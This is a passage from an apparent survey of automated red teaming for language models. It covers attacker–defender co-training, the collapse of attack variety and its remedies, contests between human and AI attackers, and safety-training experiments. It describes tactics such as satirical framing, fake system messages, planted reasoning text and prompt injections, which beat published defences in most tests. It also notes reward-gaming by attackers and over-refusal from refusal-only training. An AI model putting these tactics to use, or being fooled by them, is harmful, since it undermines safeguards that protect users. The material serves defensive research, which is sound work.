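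Finally, training may never reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee convergence to one. Two models can instead cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the attacker puts harmful requests into fictional stories and harmless ones into professional pretexts. The policy model learns to refuse stories and accept pretexts, so the attacker swaps the two styles. The policy model then reverses its rule, the attacker swaps back, and both models keep learning without getting closer to a stable strategy.

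Liu and colleagues take the policy model's success rate at avoiding harmful answers, which settles near 100%, as a sign that training gets near the safe region. But this rate comes from games against the model's own attacker, and a weak attacker would produce the same result. On outside benchmarks, the trained models still gave some harmful answers.

Even the existence of an equilibrium needs proof. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over a sequence of steps, proves that a finite zero-sum version of the game has a *value*, an average result that each side can secure whatever the other does. The proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 and lets each side choose at random among complete plans. A policy model that randomises separately at each step may be unable to reproduce such a choice if it has a limited view of the earlier steps. The proof also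 doesn't provide a training method that finds the equilibrium.

### Whether the attacker should gain from every failure

Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum game for safety training, arguing that the attacker's task becomes too easy if its reward is the policy model's reward with the sign reversed. In AdvGame, the policy model earns reward for deflecting harmful requests well, and the judge's scoring guide puts unreadable text in the same bottom band as full compliance. An attacker with reversed rewards would therefore gain as much from provoking gibberish as from obtaining dangerous instructions. It could win without disguising a harmful request convincingly, so the policy model would get little practice at seeing through disguises.

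AdvGame swaps the two goals instead of reversing the score. The attacker earns reward when the policy model mistakes one kind of request for the other, either complying with a harmful seed or deflecting a harmless one. Gibberish helps neither player, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

This objection applies less to Self-RedTeam's rewards. Suppose its classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. By the table above, the attacker gets $f-h$ when the reply to a harmful prompt is gibberish and $h+f$ when it is harmful. When the reply to a harmless prompt is gibberish, the attacker gets its worst possible score. The rewards therefore still favor attacks that elicit harmful answers, although they wrongly reward the policy model for answering harmless prompts with gibberish.

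*Be Your Own Red Teamer* also describes a zero-sum system in which gibberish should earn the attacker little. Its judge rates the severity of each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (fully carrying out the harmful request). The attacker's reward is $(\text{score}-1)/4$, so it rises only with severity. The paper justifies the zero-sum design on the grounds that it stabilises training and prevents both models' rewards from rising at once.

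The gibberish problem thus comes from reversing a score for the *quality* of an answer, and a zero-sum game based on harm can largely avoid it. Paulus and colleagues did not test the reward rule by itself. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam changes both the reward rule and the sharing of weights, so a comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### AdvGame's equilibrium

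Without a zero-sum game, the proof above no longer applies, because it relies on the attacker gaining whenever the policy model loses. Paulus and colleagues instead argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. Their objective includes the drift penalty, so for any prompt the policy model has a single best distribution of answers, given by the formula for $\pi^*$ in the previous section. This distribution doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends the prompt. Against that fixed policy, the attacker has a single best distribution of rewrites for each seed. Together, these distributions form the equilibrium.

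The argument assumes that training can change the probabilities for one prompt without affecting other prompts, as if each probability were a separate entry in a table. In a neural network, the same weights produce all the answers, so improving one answer can make another worse. How often the attacker sends each prompt therefore matters a great deal.

The ideal policy in the argument also receives the original seed and its label, whereas the real policy model receives only the rewrite. If a harmful seed and a harmless one lead to nearly identical rewrites, no single way of answering is ideal for both. The main version of AdvGame also assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, although Paulus and colleagues derive one without this assumption.

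A unique equilibrium is not necessarily a safe one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting model gives the harmful one 90% of the time. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, the result depends on how firmly the judge prefers the safe answer:

- If the judge prefers the safe answer 95% of the time, the harmful answer's probability at equilibrium is practically zero.
- If the judge prefers it only 60% of the time, the harmful answer keeps a probability of about 13.5%.

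The drift penalty causes this by lowering a policy's score as it moves away from the starting model. Self-RedTeam also uses such a penalty in training, but its theorem leaves it out. With the penalty included, the best policy gives at least a tiny probability to every answer the starting model could give, including harmful ones.

In AdvGame's argument, the attacker faces this ideal policy model, which is not available during training. AdvGame therefore judges each attack by the better of the policy model's two answers. This rewards attacks that should still work against a somewhat improved policy model.

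### One set of weights or two

Whether the attacker and the policy model share weights is a separate choice from the reward rule. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives opposing rewards to two separate models and trains them in turns. MAGIC also uses separate models, with a zero-sum safety reward. Self-RedTeam and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* use one model for both roles.

Liu and colleagues defend using one model as both attacker and defender mainly because two models would need more memory, making the method harder to use for research groups with little computing power. They also argue that an outside attacker tends to produce certain kinds of attacks, and that the policy model might learn to resist only those.

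Critics object to using the same weights for the attacker and the policy model. Wen and colleagues say that this inevitably produces conflicting *gradients*, meaning that training for the two roles pushes the weights in opposite directions. Paulus and colleagues expect shared weights to narrow the search for attacks and to encourage the attacker to refuse its task. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* presents the conflict as one advantage of sharing weights, because it should force the model to become both an inventive attacker and a robust policy model.

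Some evidence from Self-RedTeam supports the critics. Liu and colleagues found it crucial to normalise each role's rewards separately so that one model could learn from opposite signals. They also compared two Llama training runs that used the same random seed for drawing prompts. After about 200 steps, the attacker in one run had begun to refuse requests to write attacks, while the attacker in the other completed them all. When used as the policy model, the refusing version gave harmful answers to 26% of disguised harmful prompts, and the other version did so for 33%. The refusing version also complied with slightly fewer disguised harmless prompts (81% compared with 84%). Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the idea that caution learned in one role spreads to the other.

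The theorem also applies less well when the two players share weights. In the proof, each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed, but an update to a shared model can change both strategies at once. The instruction to write a jailbreak is also itself a prompt, so if the judge counts writing attacks as harmful, a model that responded safely to *every* prompt would have to refuse it. Yet the attacker's reward trains the same model to follow that instruction.

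This is also the practical danger behind Paulus and colleagues' objection to sharing, since anyone who downloads the model can give it the attack instruction. Liu and colleagues suggest using classifiers, restricting downloads, and giving the model a standing instruction to refuse requests that resemble their attack template. They accept that this instruction may fail against sophisticated jailbreaks.

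Separate models give developers more freedom in how they train the attacker. Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on worked examples covering 20 ways of rewriting a harmful request, without teaching the policy model to do the same. Separate models also let OpenAI train GPT-Red against varied defending models, which favored attacks tailored to each model's weaknesses over a single strong attack.

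## Tests of AI attackers against one another and against people

An attacker model earns reward when its attacks work, and the easiest way to keep earning it is to repeat an attack that has already worked. Training a policy model on the results would expose it to thousands of versions of one trick. Researchers who test attackers therefore measure the variety of the attacks as well as their success.

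### Success at the expense of variety

Perez and colleagues measured both the success rate and the variety of an AI attacker's questions in 2022. The questions that Gopher wrote without examples drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Showing Gopher some of its earlier successes raised the rate without much loss of variety. Fine-tuning on the successes gave a similar rate but less variety. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had settled on asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

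*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) attributes the attacker's loss of variety to its reward. Prompts that already work earn a high reward, so the attacker becomes increasingly likely to repeat them. It gets no extra reward for trying a new prompt, so even an attacker that still chooses at random may be choosing among a handful of old ones. A heavier drift penalty preserves variety only by making the attacker imitate its starting model, which is little use if that model was bad at attacking.

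Newer attackers also lose variety as they train. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports that in three co-training runs, the attacks on a given goal ended with about 62% of their original spread, while their success rate rose steeply. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, describes a similar problem in another recent system, AdvGRPO, whose developers struggled to tune a penalty against the narrowing without weakening the attacks. The attacker in *SEMA-Auto* also learns when to stop attacking, and that decision unexpectedly collapsed too.

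### How to measure variety

Self-BLEU, the oldest of the common measures, compares the wording of an attacker's prompts. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's other prompts as the references, so a high score means the attacker repeats itself. Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others and took the highest score.

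The question "If you were invisible, what would you do?" contains seven two-word sequences, four of which also occur in "If you were invisible, where would you go?" None occurs in "Suppose nobody could see you: how might you spend the day?", although the idea is the same. Self-BLEU would count the third question as new.

Embeddings are meant to catch such paraphrases. An embedding model turns a prompt $x$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The variety of $n$ attacks is then the average distance over all pairs:

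$$V = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

This measure has the opposite weakness. An attacker that applies one template to a hundred different crimes will score well because the crimes differ. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem with an attacker at OpenAI that asked for satirical opinion pieces about one wrong after another. They tried to separate an attack's style from its goal:

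$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x)P$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an embedding that lies along the directions of the attack goals. Subtracting that part should leave the tactics, such as the satirical frame. The researchers then compared the attacks using what was left of their embeddings.

Researchers can also count tactics directly. Tava matched each successful attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions of tactics, or to "other" if none was close, and calculated how evenly the attacks were spread over the eight groups. Such counts are easy to interpret, but a tactic missing from the list will end up in "other" or in the wrong group.

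An attacker can also exploit a variety score if the score is part of its reward. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised length. In one of their comparisons, attacks with seemingly high variety scores looked much alike to a human reader. Even an accurate score describes only the attacks the attacker found. A few very different attacks can have a high average distance from one another and still miss most of the policy model's weaknesses, and nobody has a full list of those weaknesses.

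### Remedies for mode collapse

Hong and colleagues paid the attacker for novelty. With $\rho$ for the attacker, $\rho_0$ for its starting model and $R(y)$ for the harmfulness of the reply $y$ to its prompt $x$, training maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0) - \lambda_E \log \rho(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The first two terms are the usual reward and drift penalty. The third rewards prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write, which keeps its choices random. The terms $B_i$ reward prompts that differ from everything the attacker has written so far in the run. One measures the difference by word overlap and the other by embeddings. Even a successful attack therefore earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it.

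The first test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as both attacker and target. The attacker added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue it with something toxic. The novelty rewards produced about as many toxic replies as plain reinforcement learning, and the prompts were much more varied by both measures. Against models that follow instructions, the novelty rewards also produced a larger number of toxic replies than plain reinforcement learning, so exploring seems to have led the attacker to stronger attacks. An earlier method that rewarded variety in the target's *replies* did little to make the prompts more varied.

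Beutel and colleagues split the task into two parts. First, a language model wrote a long list of goals, or derived them from attacks in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, with a question for grading each one, such as whether the reply explains how to embezzle money. Then the attacker learned to achieve whichever goal it was given. In the multi-step version, it attempted the same goal five times in a row during training, and from the second attempt on it received a higher reward if the attack differed from its earlier ones. The researchers multiplied the rewards together so that the attacker could not neglect any of them.

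They tested this method by attacking GPT-4 Turbo with 654 goals held back from training. Each attacker wrote ten attacks per goal, and an attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply. The table gives averages, over three training runs for each trained attacker. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Attacker | Overall variety | Style variety | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
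| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded mainly for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Rewarded for success and novelty | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, single-step training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, multi-step training | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with a reward for varied style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Separate goals and multi-step training recovered much of the variety that plain reinforcement learning removed, and most attacks still worked. The novelty method did worse here than in Hong and colleagues' own tests, but its 69% success rate is a very rough figure because results varied so much between runs.

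The table also overstates how closely the attackers followed their goals. When Beutel and colleagues graded the replies with a question specific to each goal, the success rate was 15% for single-step training and 3% for multi-step training. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke any reply that the moderation classifier would flag, largely regardless of the goal, so they would not have given a developer attacks on 654 separate goals.

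The method worked better for prompt injection, where no general classifier could replace the grading questions. Single-step training raised the success rate from 2% to 32%, and multi-step training raised it to 42%, while overall variety stayed close to that of the untrained attacker. Adding the reward for varied style reduced success to 35% but made the tactics more varied.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attack with the highest reward. If only three attacks existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, pure reward maximisation would always produce the first, while a GFlowNet would produce them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time.

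To get these probabilities, one has to divide by the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Earlier GFlowNets estimated this sum during training, and poor estimates made them unstable and could cause the collapse they were meant to prevent. Kwon and colleagues compare two prompts at a time, so that the sum cancels, much as $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO:

$$L = \left[\log \frac{\rho(x_1)}{\rho(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

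Here $R(x)$ is the average harmfulness of the replies to prompt $x$. If $x_1$ has twice the reward of $x_2$, the loss is zero when the attacker is twice as likely to write $x_1$ as $x_2$. The method skips pairs whose rewards barely differ, since the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to prompts with very improbable wording, because toxicity classifiers tend to give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3 and an attacker can get stuck producing it. The new method found 134 distinct attacks, with a success rate of 92%, while the earlier GFlowNet had found 17.

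Varied instructions can also limit the loss of variety in attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker thousands of combinations of goals and disguises. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training and from 21% to 29% on new ones, and its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, so the trade-off between success and variety that Perez and colleagues saw does not always hold. Adding a reward for variety improved both success and variety in some runs, but it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed.

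OpenAI found that early versions of GPT-Red often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single defending model. In a later test with nine defending models, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific models.

Success also depends on how an attacker uses its attempts. OpenAI gave an attacker without special training a fixed number of queries to the target. The attacker succeeded more often when it read each response and revised its attack than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with more queries. Training also helps. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the trained attacker GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making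 progress.

### Human attacks from existing collections

The simplest way to compare AI attackers with people is to reuse attacks written by people. Perez and colleagues compared AI-written questions with 2,598 opening questions from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. Their reinforcement-learning attacker with the strongest drift penalty wrote questions that were about as successful and varied as the workers' questions.

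However, about 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the reinforcement-learning attackers and 2.3% of those from Gopher without examples. A chatbot that is abusive only when provoked has a different fault from one that insults a polite user, and Perez and colleagues concluded that human and AI red teaming complement each other.

The comparison between the trained attacker and people was not quite fair to the people. They had written their questions for an earlier project and could not adapt them to the Gopher chatbot, while the attacker had learned from the chatbot's replies. The classifier that judged the replies was trained on the dataset that contained the people's questions, so it may have been more accurate on replies to those questions than on replies to the attacker's.

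Diao and colleagues reported a much larger gap in favour of AI. The hardest prompts from their system, AutoRed, succeeded against GPT-4o 82% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time. Four published collections that they label human red teaming stayed below 8% on all eight models tested. But AutoRed kept only the prompts that its verifier predicted would succeed against all six of its practice models, while the other collections were not filtered this way for the test. Diao and colleagues also note that developers may have trained on older public collections. The result is therefore better evidence of the age of the human prompts than of how well people can attack a new model.

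*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares attack methods instead of finished prompts. Its AI agent chooses from a library of methods and can propose new ones. Its attacks succeeded 75% of the time when it could use only methods that people had developed, and 78% when it could use only methods it had proposed. The agent carried out the attacks in both cases, so the small difference shows only that an agent can build a library about as useful as the one people developed.

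### Manual and automated attempts on Crucible

Live human attackers can adapt to the target's responses. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site where the security company Dreadnode sets challenges such as extracting a secret from a protected model. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. But when people succeeded by hand, they were often about five times faster.

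Automated attacks here include simple scripts that send hundreds of variations, as well as AI attackers. Users also chose their own methods, and those who can write such a script may be better attackers anyway. The researchers had no record of who used automation, so they inferred it from behaviour. Their first rule labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual. The manual group therefore includes many people who quickly gave up, which makes it hard to separate the effect of automation from that of persistence.

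Attempts that mixed manual and automated sessions succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated attempts. Human involvement may have lowered the success rate, but it is just as likely that people turned to scripts after failing to solve a challenge by hand, which would mean the mixed group contains harder problems.

### People and algorithms against twelve defences

The most careful comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three defences added protective wording to the prompt, three trained the model on attacks, four used a separate model to screen for attacks, and two relied on a test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported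 attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues used *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker develops against a particular defence, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

The tests used three kinds of automated attack. A gradient-based attack used the model's internal calculations to choose replacement words. A reinforcement-learning attacker read the description of the defence, made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per goal, and saw the response and a score after each attempt. A search attack kept a pool of promising injections and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve them, using written feedback on earlier attempts and a score from 1 to 10.

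For the human attacks, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that the site inserted into material an AI agent would read, such as an email, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

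| Attacker | Defences attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | One jailbreak defence | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | Two jailbreak defences | 98% and 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | Two prompt-injection defences | Bypassed in every case |
| Search, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target | Seven prompt-injection defences | 71–99% |
| Search, with GPT-5 Mini as the target | The same seven | 47–81% |
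| People | Prompt-injection defences | At least one success in every scenario |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants and the search attack directly on the 29 scenarios that both had tried. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

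The 100% is the contestants' combined success rate. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and only one of them had to succeed, while the search attack had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. Even this comparison is rough, because contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

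More runs would probably help the search attack. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between its runs and expected restarts to improve it considerably. For example, if one run had a 20% chance of breaking a scenario, ten independent runs would have about an 89% chance of breaking it at least once.

Other conditions favoured the search attack. Contestants did not know whether a defence was in place or which model they were attacking. The search attack received the detector's confidence score when it attacked a screening model, and it didn't have to keep its text short.

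In the human results, how secure a system looks also depends on whether we count successful submissions or systems broken at least once. In one challenge, people attacked GPT-5 Mini, and the defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. The system looks almost secure by the first count, since only 0.2% of submissions succeeded, but at least one person broke it.

### GPT-Red and human contestants

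By July 2026, an AI attacker had outperformed the average human contestant on one set of prompt-injection tasks. OpenAI took scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, removed the contestants' text, and had its own models write new attacks on GPT-5.1. The ordinary GPT-5.5 matched the contestants' average success rate with a single attack and no access to the target. It did considerably better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, far above the contestants' average.

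GPT-Red had several advantages. It could test attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting one. In this kind of set-up, it receives feedback from judge models and often the probabilities that the target assigned to its own words, which an ordinary chat window does not show. It had also trained against various earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1, although the competition's scenarios differed from those used in training.

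Nasr and colleagues warn that most submissions to an open competition may come from inexperienced people or from people who send the same thing repeatedly, so the average contestant is a poor guide to what a skilled one can do. GPT-Red's lead over the average contestant is strong evidence that it can replace many ordinary human attempts, but weaker evidence that it would beat the best contestants.

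OpenAI cautions that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and multi-turn attacks.

None of the comparisons above isolates attacks over long conversations, in which an attacker can build up a harmless-looking context and change direction when the model becomes cautious. People may still have an advantage in these attacks, but the single-message results cannot show whether they do.

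### What people still contribute

One advantage of human attackers is that they differ from one another. The best all-round contestant failed in about a quarter of the 29 shared scenarios, but someone else succeeded in each of those. Reproducing this variety with a single attacker model may require varied instructions, repeated runs or several separately trained copies. These are all cheaper than hiring 500 people, but nobody has yet compared a crowd and a set of AI attackers given the same amount of time and number of attempts.

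People have less of an advantage in inventing tactics than they did a year ago. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues examined the search attack's output and found encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and false system messages, but no entirely new strategy. GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, later found that it could plant text resembling the target's own reasoning, which the target then treated as its own. Outside researchers found the same weakness at around the same time, but GPT-Red reached it independently.

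In GPT-Red's scenarios, OpenAI has already chosen the goal and where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result or a small set of files. GPT-Red can find a new way to exploit that opening, but it has little chance to notice that another part of a product is exposed. Attack goals often come from people as well. Beutel and colleagues built their jailbreak goals from attacks that crowdworkers had written two years earlier, so any kind of harm those workers overlooked would also be missing from the attacker's training.

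People also check whether attacks scored as successful really worked. Nasr and colleagues verified their automated attacks by hand because an attacker can learn to fool the scoring program instead of the target. Their competition also needed human judges because the automatic check was sometimes wrong and contestants could appeal.

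## Training experiments with attacks written in advance or in rounds

To measure how much a policy model gains from training on attacks, researchers have to train it on them and then test it on other prompts, because the attacker's success rate doesn't measure that gain.

### The prompts used in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues used the same pool of human- and machine-written attack prompts in every reinforcement learning run of their December 2022 *Constitutional AI* experiments.

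| Source of attack prompts | Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42,496 | 42,496 |
| Language model | 140,335 | 631,477 |
| Share written by the model | 77% | 94% |

The reinforcement learning runs also used 609,596 ordinary requests, nearly half of all the prompts, to keep the policy model helpful. The preference model, which scored the answers, had learned harmlessness from AI comparisons on the 182,831 attack prompts from the supervised stage, so about 73% of the attacks in reinforcement learning were new to it.

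Crowdworkers tested the models in open-ended conversations, choosing the better of two models' answers to each message. The researchers collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 saved versions of the models, and converted them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were more harmless than those trained with human feedback. When the judge reasoned step by step, the policy model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

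These Elo scores partly reflect the instruction to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was why the model trained on human harmlessness labels lost ground late in training. They also measured harm with a separate model that predicts how harmful a crowdworker would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, on 64 held-out attack prompts, the model trained on human labels became less harmful as training went on, as did the models trained with AI feedback. Training on human labels therefore also reduced harm, and some of the gap in Elo scores comes from style.

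Every run used the same prompts, so the experiment compares sources of feedback but cannot isolate the value of AI-written attacks. Measuring that value would require another run with the same AI feedback but only the 42,496 human-written prompts. The comparison of feedback is also partly confounded, because the AI-feedback runs started from a model already fine-tuned on its own corrected answers and the human-feedback runs did not.

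Bai and colleagues named robustness as a remaining problem and asked whether models could become essentially immune to red-team attacks. They hoped to scale up automated red teaming for this purpose. They also proposed repeatedly updating the preference model with new AI feedback, so that it would keep up with the policy model's changing answers. They warned that developers who need less human feedback may release models that people have not thoroughly observed.

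### Attack and repair in rounds, 2023–2024

The next experiments updated the attacks as the policy model improved, but they used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built both the attacker and the policy model from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. People supplied about 2,400 attack prompts, and the researchers used roughly 1,700 for training and the rest for testing.

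In each round, the attacker received attacks that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones. The policy model answered them, and two existing preference models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker on its successes and the policy model on its answers that scored well for both qualities. One blunt refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out. This filter discouraged the policy model from learning to refuse everything.

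The table gives the share of answers that the safety preference model classed as violations.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's crowdworker attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

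After two rounds, the policy model looked about three times as safe on the fixed tests, but the attacker's newest prompts still worked almost a third of the time, which a developer using only the fixed tests would have missed.

Human annotators saw a smaller improvement. On the researchers' own attacks, they found violations in 17.2% of answers before training and 8.0% after it. The safety preference model that graded the tests seems to miss violations by fairly safe models in general, so the human figures are more reliable. On the same prompts, it counted fewer violations than people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which weren't trained against it. The preference model also selected the training answers, so the policy model may have learned to write answers that it scores too favorably.

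Helpfulness on the researchers' own prompts was 3–4% lower after the fourth round than after the first, but barely changed on an outside test. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only about 10% of new attacks were succeeding, too few to provide enough useful training data. They expected further progress to require other kinds of attack or human red teamers.

*Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller experiment of the same type. GPT-3.5 imitated attacks that people had written, and the policy models were two versions of Alpaca, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, the researchers first tested the policy model on a starting set of attacks. GPT-3.5 then wrote variations on those that still worked, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy model to answer them with a stock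 refusal.

GPT-3.5 also rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 10. On attacks like those used in training, the smaller model's average fell from 8.49 to nearly zero. The protection extended only partly to 51 attacks that other researchers had written by hand, on which the average fell from 6.63 to about 2.

Starting with more attacks did not always help. With 80 starting attacks, the larger model's average score on the hand-written test fell from 6.33 to 1.06, but with 240 it fell only to 4.57. The researchers saw signs of overfitting in some runs, where the model added stray text to its refusals and the judge rated the result as more harmful. This was particularly common when they trained on the same prompts in every round, and writing new prompts reduced the problem.

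Deng and colleagues also checked the models on five standard tests of reading and reasoning. Most scores moved by less than one percentage point, and the largest drop was 6.3 points. Training only on examples that end in a refusal risks making a model refuse harmless requests too, and none of these tests measures that.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) sought varied attacks from the start, using a search that covers many combinations of risk and attack style. Running it 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, a model that already had safety training, produced 1,500 attacks. After one round of supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 95% to 0.7% with Meta's classifier Llama Guard. Helpfulness fell by 0.5%, which the researchers attributed to training only on attacks. They thought mixing in ordinary requests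 would probably prevent this loss, but they did not test it. *Rainbow Teaming* also describes running the search again on the fine-tuned model, which is a harder test than repeating attacks found on the old one. The researchers expected several rounds of search and training to make the model even more robust.

An experiment in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) also supports training on varied attacks, at least for one small model and six automated attack methods. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's Gemma-2b-it to refuse the attacks from each method, then tested every copy on the attacks from all six. One method trained the attacker as a GFlowNet, which learns to generate many different effective attacks, and then fine-tuned it on the successful attacks it had collected. The copy trained on this method's attacks was the best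 at resisting unseen attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, and none of the other copies could resist this method's attacks.

All these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The policy models were small or had little safety training by current standards, and they started with high violation rates, so they had plenty of room to improve.

### ReSI and the choice of attacks in each round

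The 2023 experiments used the same recipe in every round, whereas *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) changes the recipe as the policy model's weaknesses change. It draws on three AI attack methods and three training methods. One attack method uses the attacker from MAGIC, the co-training system of Wen and colleagues.

The first training method is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with similar harmless ones. It comes from an automated safety-training agent that *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes. The second teaches the policy model to criticise its own answers and judge whether they are safe. The third is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request, or for an answer to a harmless request that is both safe and fully compliant.

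A round runs as follows.

1. The three attack methods attack the current policy model, and the system keeps only the attacks that succeed.
2. In short trials, the system tries combinations of one attack method and one training method, with 512 successful attacks from each source. It may repeat one trial with up to 2,048 attacks if a small gain suggests that more data would help.
3. The two best combinations go on to full training with all available attacks. An AI agent, GPT-4o, chooses adjustments when the results fall short, such as adding a second source of attacks or more harmless requests.
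4. A new version replaces the current one only if it is safer and has kept its willingness to answer harmless requests and its ability to follow instructions, within a small tolerance.

In step 4, the system measures losses against the original model. If it compared each version with the previous one, a series of small losses could go unnoticed and add up to a large one.

Zheng and colleagues tested four models. The table's first four result columns give attack success rates before and after training, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

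| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1 → 0.5 | 3.8 → 0 | 72 → 4 | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2 → 2.6 | 53.5 → 3.0 | 98 → 18 | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2 → 0.7 | 33.3 → 2.0 | 100 → 0 | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | 2.1 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 82 → 6 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 |

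WildJailbreak supplied the requests for training, so its separate test prompts are the easiest test. H-CoT and X-Teaming are the real held-out tests because they use tactics that none of the three attack methods was built on. H-CoT interferes with a model's written reasoning, and X-Teaming uses several AI agents that adapt an attack over a long conversation. The improvement on X-Teaming is the most impressive result because 56.7% of these attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of four leading commercial and open models also tested.

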